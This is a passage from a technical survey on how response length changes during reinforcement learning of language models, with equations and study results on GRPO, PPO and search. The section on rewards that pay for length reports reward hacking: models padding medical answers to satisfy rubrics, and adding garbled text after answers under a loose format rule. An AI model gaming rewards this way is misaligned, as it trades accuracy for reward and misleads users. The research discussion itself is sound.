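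$$\frac{1444-0.256\times 4096}{0.744}\approx 531 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{861-0.032\times 4096}{0.968}\approx 754$$

tokens for the responses that ended by themselves. So the trained model wrote longer answers when it finished, but finished far more often. A curve of average length would have shown only a steep decline.

### Programming with shorter responses

In one programming study, reward rose while responses got shorter. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B on 374 short Python exercises, using GRPO with a cap of 4,096 tokens. The reward was the share of unit tests that a program passed, with a penalty of 0.25 if the response contained no properly marked code. On separate test exercises, the average reward rose from 0.49 to 0.88 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.61 to 0.88 for GLM4 9B. The median response length of both models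 fell during training.

Plesner and colleagues read responses from early in training and found that both models already wrote long and sometimes repetitive chains of thought, with many paragraphs that began with "Wait" or "Alternatively". Some responses ran out of tokens before presenting a program.

The idealized update predicts a decline in such a situation, because the longest responses receive the lowest reward. Suppose 40% of responses reach the cap and receive −0.25, while the rest average 2,000 tokens and a reward of 0.8, with no relation between length and reward among them. The covariance is then

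$$0.4\times 0.6\times(4096-2000)\times(-0.25-0.8)\approx -528,$$

and length falls quickly. These shares are invented, since Plesner and colleagues did not measure how many responses ran out of tokens. For the same reason, they could not separate learning to solve the exercises from learning to finish in time.

The researchers mainly wanted to study faulty rewards. In some runs they inverted all the test results for a random 10% of the groups of responses, so that failing programs received high rewards and working ones received low rewards. Response length still fell in much the same way. The penalty for missing code applied throughout, so training still favored finished responses even when the test results were misleading. Length fell even though their version of GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, which softens the penalty on long wrong responses.

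### Images and sound

Questions about fine details in images give a model less reason to write at length. In *Reinforcement Learning with Visually Attributable On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on about 6,200 such questions, such as one about the colour of a small helmet in a crowded scene. They prompted the model to give only the letter of its chosen option and capped responses at 1,024 tokens. The average reward was between 0.4 and 0.5 over the first 20 steps and between 0.65 and 0.75 once training was past its midpoint, while average length fluctuated and ended roughly where it began.

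Xie and colleagues regard the flat length curve as a good sign. They argue that a model that writes longer responses can mention more candidate answers, so its reward may rise even if it sees the image no better. But their method adds a step to plain reinforcement learning. A second copy of the model sees an enlarged crop of the relevant part of the image and re-scores the tokens of each response, and the algorithm uses some of these scores to adjust the advantages. These adjustments may have helped keep length stable, so the run is weaker evidence than the mathematics and programming runs about the effect of rewarding correct answers alone.

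In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with GRPO on about 40,000 questions about audio clips. They rewarded correct answers, correct formatting, and reasoning that met a list of criteria, which another model wrote and updated during training. Longer reasoning can satisfy more criteria, so they added a term that lowers the reward in proportion to length. Accuracy on one benchmark of spoken language rose from 60.6% to 65.9%, and the length of the reasoning stabilized. Because the researchers built pressure towards both longer and shorter reasoning into the reward, the final length reflects the balance between the two.

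Yu and colleagues also give a reason why the best length should differ between questions. Some audio questions require several steps of inference, but a model can answer others just by hearing the clip correctly. On the second kind, they argue, more reasoning uses more computation and gives the model more chances to invent details.

Response length can also change direction within a run, as it did in the experiments with likelihood-based rewards described earlier. A researcher who stopped such a run during the initial drop would have concluded that reinforcement learning shortens responses.

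### When responses grow

The main runs with comparable records differ in several respects at once.

| Starting model | Training problems | Algorithm | Length cap (tokens) | Score or reward | Response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | mathematics, code, logic | GRPO | 32,768, later 65,536 | AIME 2024: 15.6% to 77.9% | rose |
| Ling-2.5-1T-Base (Ring-Zero, first stage) | easier, then harder problems | policy gradient with GRPO's advantages | 4,000 rising to 64,000 | AIME 2026: 84.2% at the end | rose |
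| Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH problems | PPO | 3,072 | MATH500: 71.6% to 79.8% | about level |
| Qwen3 8B | Python exercises | GRPO | 4,096 | test reward: 0.49 to 0.88 | fell |
| Qwen3.5-4B | details in images | GRPO with a teacher's corrections | 1,024 | training reward: 0.4–0.5 to 0.65–0.75 | level |

The runs in which length grew had much larger caps and models, and they lasted longer. R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million responses during training, compared with about 200,000 for each programming run and 50,000 for the run on images. The runs differ in several ways at once, so comparing the rows can't establish which difference matters. Experiments that change a single setting are more informative. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* compares two runs with the same algorithm and starting model but different training data. Length grew in one and collapsed in the other, so neither the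 algorithm nor the starting model's habits can determine the direction alone, and any influence they have depends on the training problems.

With that caution, the record suggests four conditions that affect whether responses grow.

The length of a model's responses at the start of training may affect whether they grow or shrink. Brief responses have room to grow, while a model that often runs out of tokens can gain reward by finishing sooner. R1-Zero and the programming runs fit this pattern. But starting length is not enough to explain the results, because Qwen3-4B-Base also wrote brief responses to mathematics problems and they stayed brief, while Kimi k1.5 began with long chains of thought and its responses still grew.

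**Problem difficulty.** Qwen3-4B-Base already solved most MATH500 problems in fewer than 500 tokens, so it probably had little to gain from writing more. Ring-Zero's responses kept growing after the switch to harder problems, and Kimi k1.5's grew fastest on the hardest benchmarks. Responses presumably grow when additional steps can turn a wrong answer into a right one. If a problem is hard because the model lacks a fact or misreads an image, more working may not help.

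Growth in response length is best documented in competition mathematics, where a model can check a result or try another method by writing more text. A short Python exercise leaves less room for this, and a question about the colour of a helmet leaves even less. Even within one task, a prompt that asks for a single letter tends to produce a shorter response than one that asks for step-by-step reasoning.

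**Length cap.** A cap on response length limits growth directly and also penalizes long responses. Raising the cap removes part of that penalty. In the comparison on the smaller Ring model, doubling the cap produced much longer responses but hardly any more reward. However, a low cap doesn't explain every run in which response length stayed flat. In the runs of Yin and colleagues, the median MATH500 response was less than a fifth as long as the training cap allowed.

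The choice of algorithm also affects how fast responses lengthen. Tang and colleagues trained the 104-billion-parameter model on the same data with four algorithms. Two variants of GRPO that give more weight to improbable tokens increased both response length and reward faster than GRPO did, but they were less stable. The fourth algorithm, group sequence policy optimization, lengthened responses very little.

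## The view that longer responses are learned search

One explanation for the growth in length is that reinforcement learning teaches a model to search. The model tries an approach, checks the result and tries something else if the check fails. With more attempts, the model uses more tokens and finds more right answers, so response length and accuracy rise together.

### DeepSeek's account and the "aha moment"

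DeepSeek interprets the longer responses in the R1-Zero run as learned search. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model began to reflect and explore alternatives as it reasoned for longer.

To measure reflection, three people drew up a list of ten words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". The number of these words in the model's responses rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, turned up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

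DeepSeek also published a passage in which an intermediate version of the model tried to find the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x$. The model squared the equation twice and reached a fourth-degree polynomial. Then it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the original equation. DeepSeek called this an aha moment for the researchers too.

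The text clearly changed in the direction expected under the search view, and nobody gave the model examples of reflection before the reinforcement learning. Base models sometimes write such passages too, so reinforcement learning may not have created the habit. None of this shows that reflection improved the answers. A response five times as long contains five times as many of the listed words even if the model uses them at the same rate, and the list includes "but" and "however", which are common in any argument. The spike in "wait" came at about the time DeepSeek doubled the length cap. The printed passage breaks off while the model is repeating its earlier squaring steps, before it finds an error or an answer.

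d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for such moments systematically. They trained models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO, mostly on mathematics but also on cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, and had GPT-4o judge whether each response changed strategy partway through. Of more than a million responses, about 6.3% did. The share did not grow with training, and the responses that changed strategy were usually less accurate than the rest.

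That last comparison could mislead, because a model may reconsider mainly when its answer is already going wrong. The researchers therefore also triggered reconsideration themselves, by repeating the question with an added sentence telling the model to think again. When the model's first response had been highly uncertain, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 8.4 points. So reconsidering can help, but these models had not learned to do it at the right times. They may not have trained long enough to learn this, since training lasted at most 1,000 steps and improved mathematics scores by only four to eight points. R1-Zero itself hardly used "wait" that early in training.

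Final answers also show only part of what a change of mind does. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of rebus puzzles, also tracks the reasoning, and includes cases in which a model produced the right answer partway through but still failed.

### Retrying with a check

The case for learned search rests more on a simple mechanism than on these passages. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 10% of its attempts, as in the earlier pass@k example, and can always tell whether an answer is right. If it keeps trying within one response until it succeeds, it has the same 57% chance of success with room for eight attempts, and an 81.5% chance with room for sixteen. Unlike in pass@k, the model picks out the right answer itself and gets the reward for it.

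Now suppose the check always accepts right answers but also accepts 10% of wrong ones. On each attempt the model has a 10% chance of accepting a right answer and a 9% chance of accepting a wrong one. However long it continues, the answer it accepts is right with probability 0.10/0.19, or about 53%. In general, with a success rate of p per attempt and a false acceptance rate of f, accuracy cannot exceed

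$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}.$$

| Attempts allowed | Perfect check | Check that accepts 10% of wrong answers | No check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 57% | 43% | 10% |
| 16 | 81.5% | 51% | 10% |
| no limit | 100% | 53% | 10% |

The checker sets the ceiling. To reach 90% on this problem, the model could afford to accept only about 1.2% of wrong answers.

The example assumes that attempts are independent. In a real response the model can see its earlier attempts, which may help it rule out an approach or lead it to repeat a mistake. It also checks its own work, so an error that misled it in the attempt may mislead it again in the check.

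Whether reinforcement learning teaches retrying is a further question, because a model can raise its reward in another way. Suppose the check is perfect, but after each failed attempt the model gives up with probability s. Its accuracy and its average number of attempts are then

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)s}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1}{p+(1-p)s}.$$

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p = 0.1 on each attempt and gives up after each failure with probability s = 0.5. It is then right 18% of the time and makes 1.8 attempts on average. If training halves s, accuracy rises to 31% and the average rises to 3.1 attempts. If training doubles p instead, accuracy rises to 33% but the average falls to 1.7. The same reward can therefore lengthen or shorten responses, depending on which change is easier to learn. Probably the best reason to expect responses to grow longer is that a habit of retrying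 helps on thousands of different problems, while learning the answer to one problem helps only on that problem.

The idealized update described earlier would not change response length in this example. Each attempt has the same odds of ending the response in success or in failure, regardless of how many came before, so correct and wrong responses are equally long on average and the covariance of length and reward is zero. The two effects of training cancel exactly here, but they may not in a real network, which shares its parameters across problems and whose tendency to retry may grow faster than its accuracy. A length cap makes the covariance negative. For example, a model that never gives up and has room for eight attempts needs about four when it succeeds and uses all eight when it fails. The search view therefore doesn't require correct responses to be longer than wrong responses to the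 same problem.

### Learning how to use a budget

Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, describe this kind of training as meta-reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy to do well at a task, while meta-reinforcement learning trains it on many tasks so that it can adapt to a new one within a few tries. In their account, each problem is a new task, each stretch of the chain of thought is a try, and the text written so far is the model's record of what has failed. The model learns a procedure for using a token budget, which it can apply to unfamiliar problems.

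Setlur and Kumar use this account to explain why responses grew longer in DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5. In their account, responses with more rounds of generating, verifying and revising are more likely to reach a correct answer, so training makes them more common, and later training amplifies the effect.

They do not expect this in every run. They argue that with a cap below about 8,192 tokens and a narrow set of problems, a model can raise its reward just by giving its already successful responses more often, which they call sharpening. This would explain why Yin and colleagues saw accuracy rise at nearly constant length in the runs on MATH problems, since the cap there was 3,072 tokens. But it also makes the account harder to refute, because its defenders can say that any run without growth had the wrong conditions.

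Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, offer a way to measure how well a model uses its budget. They divide a response into k episodes, $z_0,\dots,z_{k-1}$. After each episode they stop the model and make it answer at once. Write $J(z_{0:j})$ for the probability that this answer is right, and $J^*_j$ for the best probability that a policy could achieve at that point. The cumulative regret is

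$$\Delta_k=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\bigl(J^*_j-J(z_{0:j})\bigr)\right].$$

For example, if the best achievable probability is 1 throughout and the forced answers after each of four episodes have success rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the regret is 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.0. If the rates are instead 20%, 20%, 20% and 80%, the regret is 2.6. Rewarding only the final answer gives both responses the same expected reward, although the model made no progress in two episodes of the second response.

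Qu and colleagues applied the idea to a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, dividing its chains of thought into episodes at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". Accuracy rose with each episode in responses that had six to ten of them, but in responses with 41 to 45 it stopped rising consistently and sometimes fell. Stopping such a response early and taking a majority vote over several quick answers worked better than letting it continue, although the model could in principle have made the same comparison within its chain of thought. This is evidence against the strongest form of the search view, in which the model has learned a procedure that keeps working. The evidence is indirect because this model learned its long chains by imitation.

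Their remedy is a bonus for progress, measured by how much an episode changes the probability of a correct forced answer. On five mathematics benchmarks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 54.5% before training, 55.0% after plain GRPO, and 55.9% after training with the bonus on the same problems. The bonus also made responses slightly shorter than GRPO did. The difference in accuracy is small, but it fits the view that length matters only as a means to progress.

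### e3 and thinking past the training budget

If retrying helps only when a model can check its answers, responses should grow longer on tasks where checking is easy and not where it is hard. Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *e3* with Llama3.2-3B on two tasks. One was the game Countdown, in which the model has to combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. Finding a solution takes search, but checking one takes only a little arithmetic. The other was multiplying long numbers, where the model had little ability to verify its results.

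On Countdown, accuracy and response length both rose as the researchers raised the training cap from 512 to 2,048 tokens. A model trained with a cap of 512 to 1,024 tokens also kept solving more problems when they gave it 8 to 16 times as many tokens at test time. On multiplication, responses stayed well short of the cap, and allowing 16 times as many tokens at test time improved accuracy by at most two percentage points.

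Setlur and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on correct multiplications by a stronger model that verified its intermediate steps. After this, reinforcement learning lengthened the responses on multiplication too, and extra tokens at test time became useful. This is some of the best evidence for the search view, because the researchers changed the model's ability to check its work and then saw the effect on length. The evidence isn't perfect, since the same examples also taught the model to write at length and to multiply.

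They also traced longer responses to updates against wrong responses, which make the end token less probable too. The probability shifts to alternatives to ending the response, such as writing "Wait" and checking again. In a version of GRPO that ignored wrong responses, the number of checks and the length of responses on Countdown levelled off, and accuracy was lower. On multiplication, learning from wrong responses helped far less. However, these updates discourage ending whether or not further work would help, so they could also lengthen responses that contain no useful search.

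A small simulation shows how training can favor retrying first and direct success later in the same run. A policy repeatedly picks one of 100 actions until it finds the right one, decides to stop, or reaches its limit of 100 steps. It starts with a strong tendency to stop. GRPO first raised the average length from 15 to 45 steps by making the policy less likely to stop. Once the policy had found the right action often enough, it learned to choose that action directly, and length fell while reward kept rising. Setlur and colleagues did not see this reversal in their language models, for which shortcuts to the right answer are much harder to find.

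The training cap mattered a good deal for competition mathematics. When the model trained on easy problems, a cap of 4,000 tokens gave the best results at a test-time limit of 4,000, but results did not improve between 8,000 and 32,000. A cap of 8,000 gave the best results with longer responses, and a cap of 16,000 made training less effective. On hard problems, however, the 8,000-token cap discouraged long attempts because many ran out of tokens before reaching an answer. The researchers therefore trained Qwen3-1.7B on easy problems with a cap of 8,000 tokens, then on harder ones with a cap of 16,000.

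This raised its pass@1 on AIME 2025 from 35.5% to 43.8%. Accuracy continued to improve up to 32,000 tokens at test time, twice the longest training cap, while the other open models tested gained almost nothing between 16,000 and 32,000. Setlur and colleagues note that Qwen3's developers had used outputs of up to 32,000 tokens in later training, so responses of that length were probably not new to the model. They also found that the model began to repeat itself beyond a certain length, which prevented further gains.

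### Why long searches may need encouragement

A model can only learn from long searches if it sometimes produces them. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, argue that this is the main obstacle. If the model has a probability of at least ε of ending its response at every step, its chance of reaching length L is at most

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{L-1}.$$

The proof multiplies the chances of continuing at each step. With ε = 0.001, the bound is about 0.7% at 5,000 tokens and 0.005% at 10,000.

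The strength of the bound depends on the size of ε. A language model always gives the end token some probability, but in the middle of a calculation that probability may be one in a billion, and then the bound is practically 100% even at 10,000 tokens. So the result alone can't show that long responses are rare. Wang and colleagues' measurements are more persuasive. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, response length and accuracy levelled off together. With group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), length kept growing, but slowly.

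They responded by changing the reward for wrong answers. Each problem has a target length somewhat longer than the initial model's response. A wrong response loses reward in proportion to how far it falls short of the target, while a correct response has no length requirement. A second penalty applies when the same ten-token sequence appears too often. The cap was 8,192 tokens in training and 32,000 in testing.

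| Starting model | Algorithm | Average on five mathematics benchmarks, without the added rewards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | GSPO | 30.6% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | GSPO | 49.4% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | GRPO | 43.6% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GSPO | 56.3% | 58.8% |
| Llama-OctoThinker-3B-Base | GSPO | 22.6% | 25.6% |

The averages rose for every model, although with GRPO the score on AIME 2025 fell from 18.7% to 16.4%. As the researchers raised the cap at test time from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the models trained with the added rewards kept improving, while the others levelled off or got worse.

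Their control experiments show why length alone is a poor target. With only the length incentive, responses became very long and accuracy rose, but much of the text was repetition. With only the repetition penalty, responses stayed short. Combining the two gave the highest and most stable accuracy. When the researchers required 8,000 extra tokens at once rather than a few hundred, the model repeated itself in loops. When they directly rewarded the number of distinct ten-token sequences, the model produced random characters and irrelevant symbols, and accuracy dropped.

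These results suggest that plain reinforcement learning does not teach the model all the search that would be useful, but they do not establish that the extra tokens at answer time account for the gain. The added rewards also kept the model's responses more varied during training, so it may have learned better solutions from a wider range of attempts.

### When a length bonus was necessary

Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, give another reason why plain training might not lengthen responses. Their PPO recipe penalizes drift from a reference model and sums the penalty over tokens. The expected penalty at each token is never negative, so longer responses tend to be penalized more. To offset this, they gave 20% of the reward's weight to an exploration bonus and the other 80% to correctness. In its simplest form, the bonus is −C divided by the number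 of tokens, for some constant C. It encourages growth mainly in short responses, since going from 500 to 1,000 tokens raises the bonus 55 times as much as going from 5,000 to 5,500.

Whether the bonus was necessary depended on the model and the task. With a reward for correct answers alone, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote longer responses in mathematics but not in programming, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not do so even in mathematics. With the bonus, responses grew where they had not before, and the models began to backtrack and verify results. This is consistent with the search view if the models differed in how often they retried at the start or how well they could check their work. For example, Qwen may have found it easier to redo a calculation than to work out what a program would do. Ye and colleagues did not measure these abilities, so this is a guess.

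The effect on accuracy is less clear. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solved four of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 (13.3%) before training with an exploration bonus and seven (23.3%) after. A majority vote over the original model's answers, using about 8,192 tokens per problem, solved six (20%). On MATH-500, a trained Llama model scored 73.4%, compared with 61.8% for a majority vote over the original model's answers. But the trained model had first learned from another model's long chains of thought, which alone had raised its score to 70.2%.

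In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to models that had already learned from long chains of thought. When they rewarded only correct answers, responses grew until many exceeded the 16,000-token window and accuracy fell. They then made the reward depend on length as well. A short correct response earns the most and a short wrong one the least, so the model should stop early only if it is likely to be right. This change made training more stable and improved accuracy.

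When Yeo and colleagues lowered the reward for correct answers relative to wrong ones, responses became longer. They suggest that the model then needed more confidence in an answer before stopping was worthwhile, which is how a search with a sensible stopping rule should behave. With enough training, however, the model started to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating itself, and it used "alternatively" less often.

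Such experiences have led some researchers to encourage length only temporarily. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) describes a reward that favours longer responses early in training and shorter ones after accuracy levels off. When the reward includes a length bonus, longer responses are not evidence that the model discovered search by itself, and only their effect on accuracy is informative.

### What the search view predicts

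If models learn to retry, responses should grow most on hard problems that they can sometimes solve. A model that can check its answers perfectly and has no limit on attempts needs 1.1 attempts on average when each succeeds 90% of the time, and ten when each succeeds 10% of the time. DeepSeek's accuracy results by difficulty are consistent with this. On the easier levels of the MATH benchmark, R1-Zero quickly reached 90–95% accuracy, while on the hardest level it improved from about 55% to 90% during training. But any effective training would raise accuracy most where there is most room to improve, so comparing how much responses lengthen at each difficulty level is a better test than comparing accuracy.

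Preventing a model from retrying should also lower its accuracy. In the example with a perfect check, cutting the number of attempts from sixteen to eight reduces accuracy from 81.5% to 57%. With the flawed check, accuracy falls only from 51% to 43%, because it is already close to its ceiling. If shortening a model's responses doesn't reduce accuracy even on hard problems, the removed tokens were probably not part of a useful search.

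Finally, a model that has learned a general procedure should keep improving when it has more tokens than it had in training, at least until its checks or its memory of earlier attempts fail. There is no reason to expect this of a model that has only learned to write responses of a certain length. The models from Setlur and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues kept improving beyond their training length, up to 32,000 tokens, but their developers designed the training to encourage long searches. The other open models that Setlur and colleagues tested mostly did not, so rewarding correct answers does not seem to produce this general kind of search automatically.

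## The view that the training procedure lengthens responses

Responses can also grow longer during reinforcement learning even when the extra tokens do not improve the answer. Researchers who favor this explanation accept that training improves accuracy, but they attribute much of the added length to the training procedure. The reward may favor longer responses. The loss, the formula that turns advantages into changes to the network's parameters, may treat long responses differently from short ones. An algorithm that gives equal credit to every token of a successful response will also reinforce the useless ones.

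### Rewards that pay for length

Developers met this problem before they trained models on checkable answers, when they used learned rewards to make chatbots more helpful. A learned reward comes from a second network trained to predict which of two responses people prefer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that much of the increase in such rewards came from longer responses, and that a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement over models without reinforcement learning.

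Rubrics can have a similar effect. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for a good answer, which lets developers reward answers to open-ended questions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions. A grading model decided which criteria each response met, and the reward was their share of the total weight. In the medical run with the more accurate of two grading models, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

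Criteria that required a response to contain something, such as a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. An extra paragraph may therefore earn credit and will rarely lose any, so longer responses tend to get higher rewards, and the idealized update should make responses longer. The trained model met 42.5% of the criteria for content, up from 27.6%, while its score on avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

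To find out whether the longer responses were better, Mahmoud and colleagues had three other models compare them with the original model's responses, without a rubric. These judges preferred the original model on 78.4% of the questions. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. With the less accurate grading model, medical responses grew by a factor of 4.1 instead of 2.8, so grading errors may favor length too. The researchers did not test whether reweighting the criteria would change response length, and they describe the link as a correlation.

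A check of the final answer doesn't reward extra content, but the format rule can still allow it. In the smaller Ring-Zero experiment where responses kept growing while the reward stayed flat, the rule required only tags around the reasoning. Tang and colleagues read the responses and found that the model added endless garbled text after its answer. The growth stopped when they also required tags around the answer, followed immediately by the end token. The loose rule gave no extra reward for the garbled text, but it let a response that never ended earn as much as one that did, so training did little to teach the model to stop.

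Partial credit also affects length. Mistral's *Magistral* (2025) compares two rewards for programming problems on a model with 24 billion parameters. Responses grew more when the model had to pass all the tests to earn the reward than when it earned the share of tests passed. The all-or-nothing reward also led to a slightly higher score on a programming benchmark, so the additional length was not obviously wasted.

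### The length bias in GRPO

Even if the reward takes no account of length, the loss may. GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage and then averages over that response's tokens. If one leaves out clipping and the penalty for drift, each update follows the gradient of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}A_i\,\log\pi(y_{i,t}),$$

where $L_i$ is the length of response i and $y_{i,t}$ is its token at position t. Apart from the shared factor 1/G, every token has a weight of $A_i/L_i$.

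With length normalization, each token of a wrong response with an advantage of −1 has a weight of −0.01 if the response is 100 tokens long, but only −0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long. The update therefore discourages the tokens of the longer response a tenth as strongly. If two responses of these lengths are correct and have an advantage of +1, the update encourages the tokens of the shorter one ten times as strongly. Liu and colleagues conclude that length normalization favors shorter correct responses and longer wrong ones, and that this may account for part of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's responses.

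They also examined five open-source implementations of PPO and found the same division by length in all of them, although PPO's published objective doesn't include it. They suspect that the practice comes from pretraining, where text is packed into sequences of one fixed length, so dividing by length only changes the scale. Open-Reasoner-Zero is one of the five, so its use of PPO doesn't rule out division by length as a cause of its longer responses.

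Liu and colleagues' corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), divides by a constant, such as the length cap, instead of by each response's length. It also drops the division by the standard deviation of the reward. They compared it with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

Length still rose with reward under Dr. GRPO, the corrected algorithm, but responses stopped lengthening once the reward had nearly stopped improving, whereas GRPO's continued to grow. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO made wrong responses substantially shorter without reducing accuracy. So in this experiment the bias explains some of the growth, especially in wrong responses, but not all of it.

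In a second comparison, Liu and colleagues used a Llama model with three billion parameters, which they had first trained further on mathematical text. Response length and accuracy rose together with GRPO, while Dr. GRPO improved accuracy with much less growth in length. A researcher who saw only the GRPO run might have concluded that the model was learning to reason at length.

Because Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once, these experiments alone can't show which one mattered. *Magistral* tests one of them separately, the division of advantages by their standard deviation. It compares using the standard deviation within each group, using that within a larger batch, and not dividing at all, and finds no significant effect on accuracy or on the growth of length. If this carries over to the smaller models, the division by response length probably made the difference.

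### PPO and problems the model cannot solve

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about PPO. At the end of a response, PPO subtracts the value model's last prediction from the reward. The difference, R, is negative when the answer is wrong and the prediction was too high. PPO passes R back through the response, multiplying it by λ at each token, so the last token receives R, the one before it λR, the next λ²R and so on. With a common setting of λ = 0.95, the signal halves about every 14 tokens, and its total is close to 20R for any response of more than about a hundred tokens.

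Averaging over the L tokens gives their theorem, which states that for λ < 1

$$\text{average loss}\;\propto\;-\frac{R}{L(1-\lambda)}+O\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{1-\lambda}\right).$$

Here ε is the most that the value model's prediction can change from one token to the next. If R is −0.5, the first term is about 0.1 for a response of 100 tokens and 0.01 for one of 1,000. Since training minimizes the loss, Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favors longer responses when answers are wrong. When answers are right, the sign changes and PPO favors shorter responses.

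The second term doesn't shrink as responses get longer, which limits what the theorem can establish about long responses. At 1,000 tokens, the first term is certain to outweigh the second only if ε is below 0.0005. The bound assumes the worst case, in which all the value model's errors are in the same direction, so in practice the first term may dominate even if ε is larger.

To test the idea, Fatemi and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and trained it with PPO on four olympiad problems. The model never solved any of them, and every response received a reward of −0.5. Its responses still grew longer, and the loss fell as they did. This is clear evidence that length can increase without better reasoning, but the case is extreme and the result depends on the algorithm. When the researchers used GRPO to train the same model on four unsolvable problems, its responses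 shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. All the responses had the same reward, so every advantage was zero and only the penalty for drifting from the reference model remained. The researchers suggest that shorter responses incur less of this penalty.

If failure lengthens responses, training on problems that a model can sometimes solve should shorten them. Fatemi and colleagues trained on three sets of four AIME problems, with initial average success rates of 16%, 25% and 37.5%. With both PPO and GRPO, accuracy on these problems rose while responses got shorter. They therefore propose training on hard problems first, then on solvable ones. They tried the second phase on two models that had already learned long chains of thought from R1, using PPO and only eight MATH problems.

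| Benchmark | Accuracy, 1.5B model | Tokens, 1.5B model | Accuracy, 7B model | Tokens, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2% to 81.0% | 4,842 to 1,965 | 92.9% to 90.3% | 3,718 to 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% to 30.0% | 12,104 to 6,752 | 53.3% to 51.7% | 10,510 to 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6% to 69.4% | 7,847 to 2,936 | 89.4% to 88.1% | 5,674 to 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6% to 53.1% | 2,597 to 821 | 50.7% to 58.1% | 1,093 to 701 |

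The models' responses became much shorter, while accuracy fell by only one to three points on every mathematics benchmark. Accuracy rose only on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The researchers picked checkpoints with short responses and reasonable accuracy, so other checkpoints would give a different balance between length and accuracy.

The PPO theorem isn't the only possible explanation for the shorter responses. The idealized update also predicts that length will fall, because these models' wrong responses were much longer than their correct ones. The search view is consistent with the result too, since a model that learns to reach an answer directly no longer needs to retry.

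### Does a smaller loss make a model write more?

The argument from the theorem has a gap. A long wrong response may have a smaller loss than a short one, but gradient descent changes the probability of each token the model sampled, rather than selecting the response with the smaller loss. Its effect on length therefore depends on how it changes the probability of stopping.

Suppose a model stops with the same probability q at every step, so that its average length $\bar L$ is 1/q. A response of L tokens, counting the end token, contains L − 1 decisions to continue and one decision to stop. If every token has the same weight w, an update changes the log-odds of stopping in proportion to

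$$w\bigl[(1-q)-(L-1)q\bigr]=w\left(1-\frac{L}{\bar L}\right).$$

If the average length is 1,000 tokens and a wrong response has a weight of −1, a wrong response of 100 tokens changes the log-odds of stopping by −0.9, making stopping less likely. A wrong response of 3,000 tokens changes them by +2, making stopping more likely, because the update discourages 2,999 decisions to continue as well as the one to stop. Averaged over all the responses this model writes, the changes cancel exactly, so getting every answer wrong doesn't lengthen responses if every token counts equally.

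In a second theorem, about GRPO, Fatemi and colleagues state that when the advantage is negative, lowering the probability of the end token reduces the loss. This is true of the last token, but their proof holds all the earlier tokens fixed. In a real update, the same negative advantage also pushes down the probability of continuing at those earlier tokens, which favors shorter responses.

Length normalization upsets this balance. With a weight of −1/L, the 100-token response changes the log-odds of stopping by −0.009 and the 3,000-token response changes them by +0.0007. The average change over all responses is about −0.006, so stopping becomes less likely and responses get longer.

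PPO with λ = 0.95 upsets this balance more strongly, even without length normalization. The decision to stop receives the full penalty, while a decision to continue made 100 tokens earlier receives 0.6% of it. For a typical long response in this example, the log-odds change by about 0.98R, or −0.49 when R is −0.5. Fatemi and colleagues are therefore probably right that PPO lengthens failing responses, but it does so because the penalty falls mainly on the decision to stop. The effect should fade if the value model learns to expect failure, because R then approaches zero. They argue that a penalty on changes to the value model prevents it from learning this.

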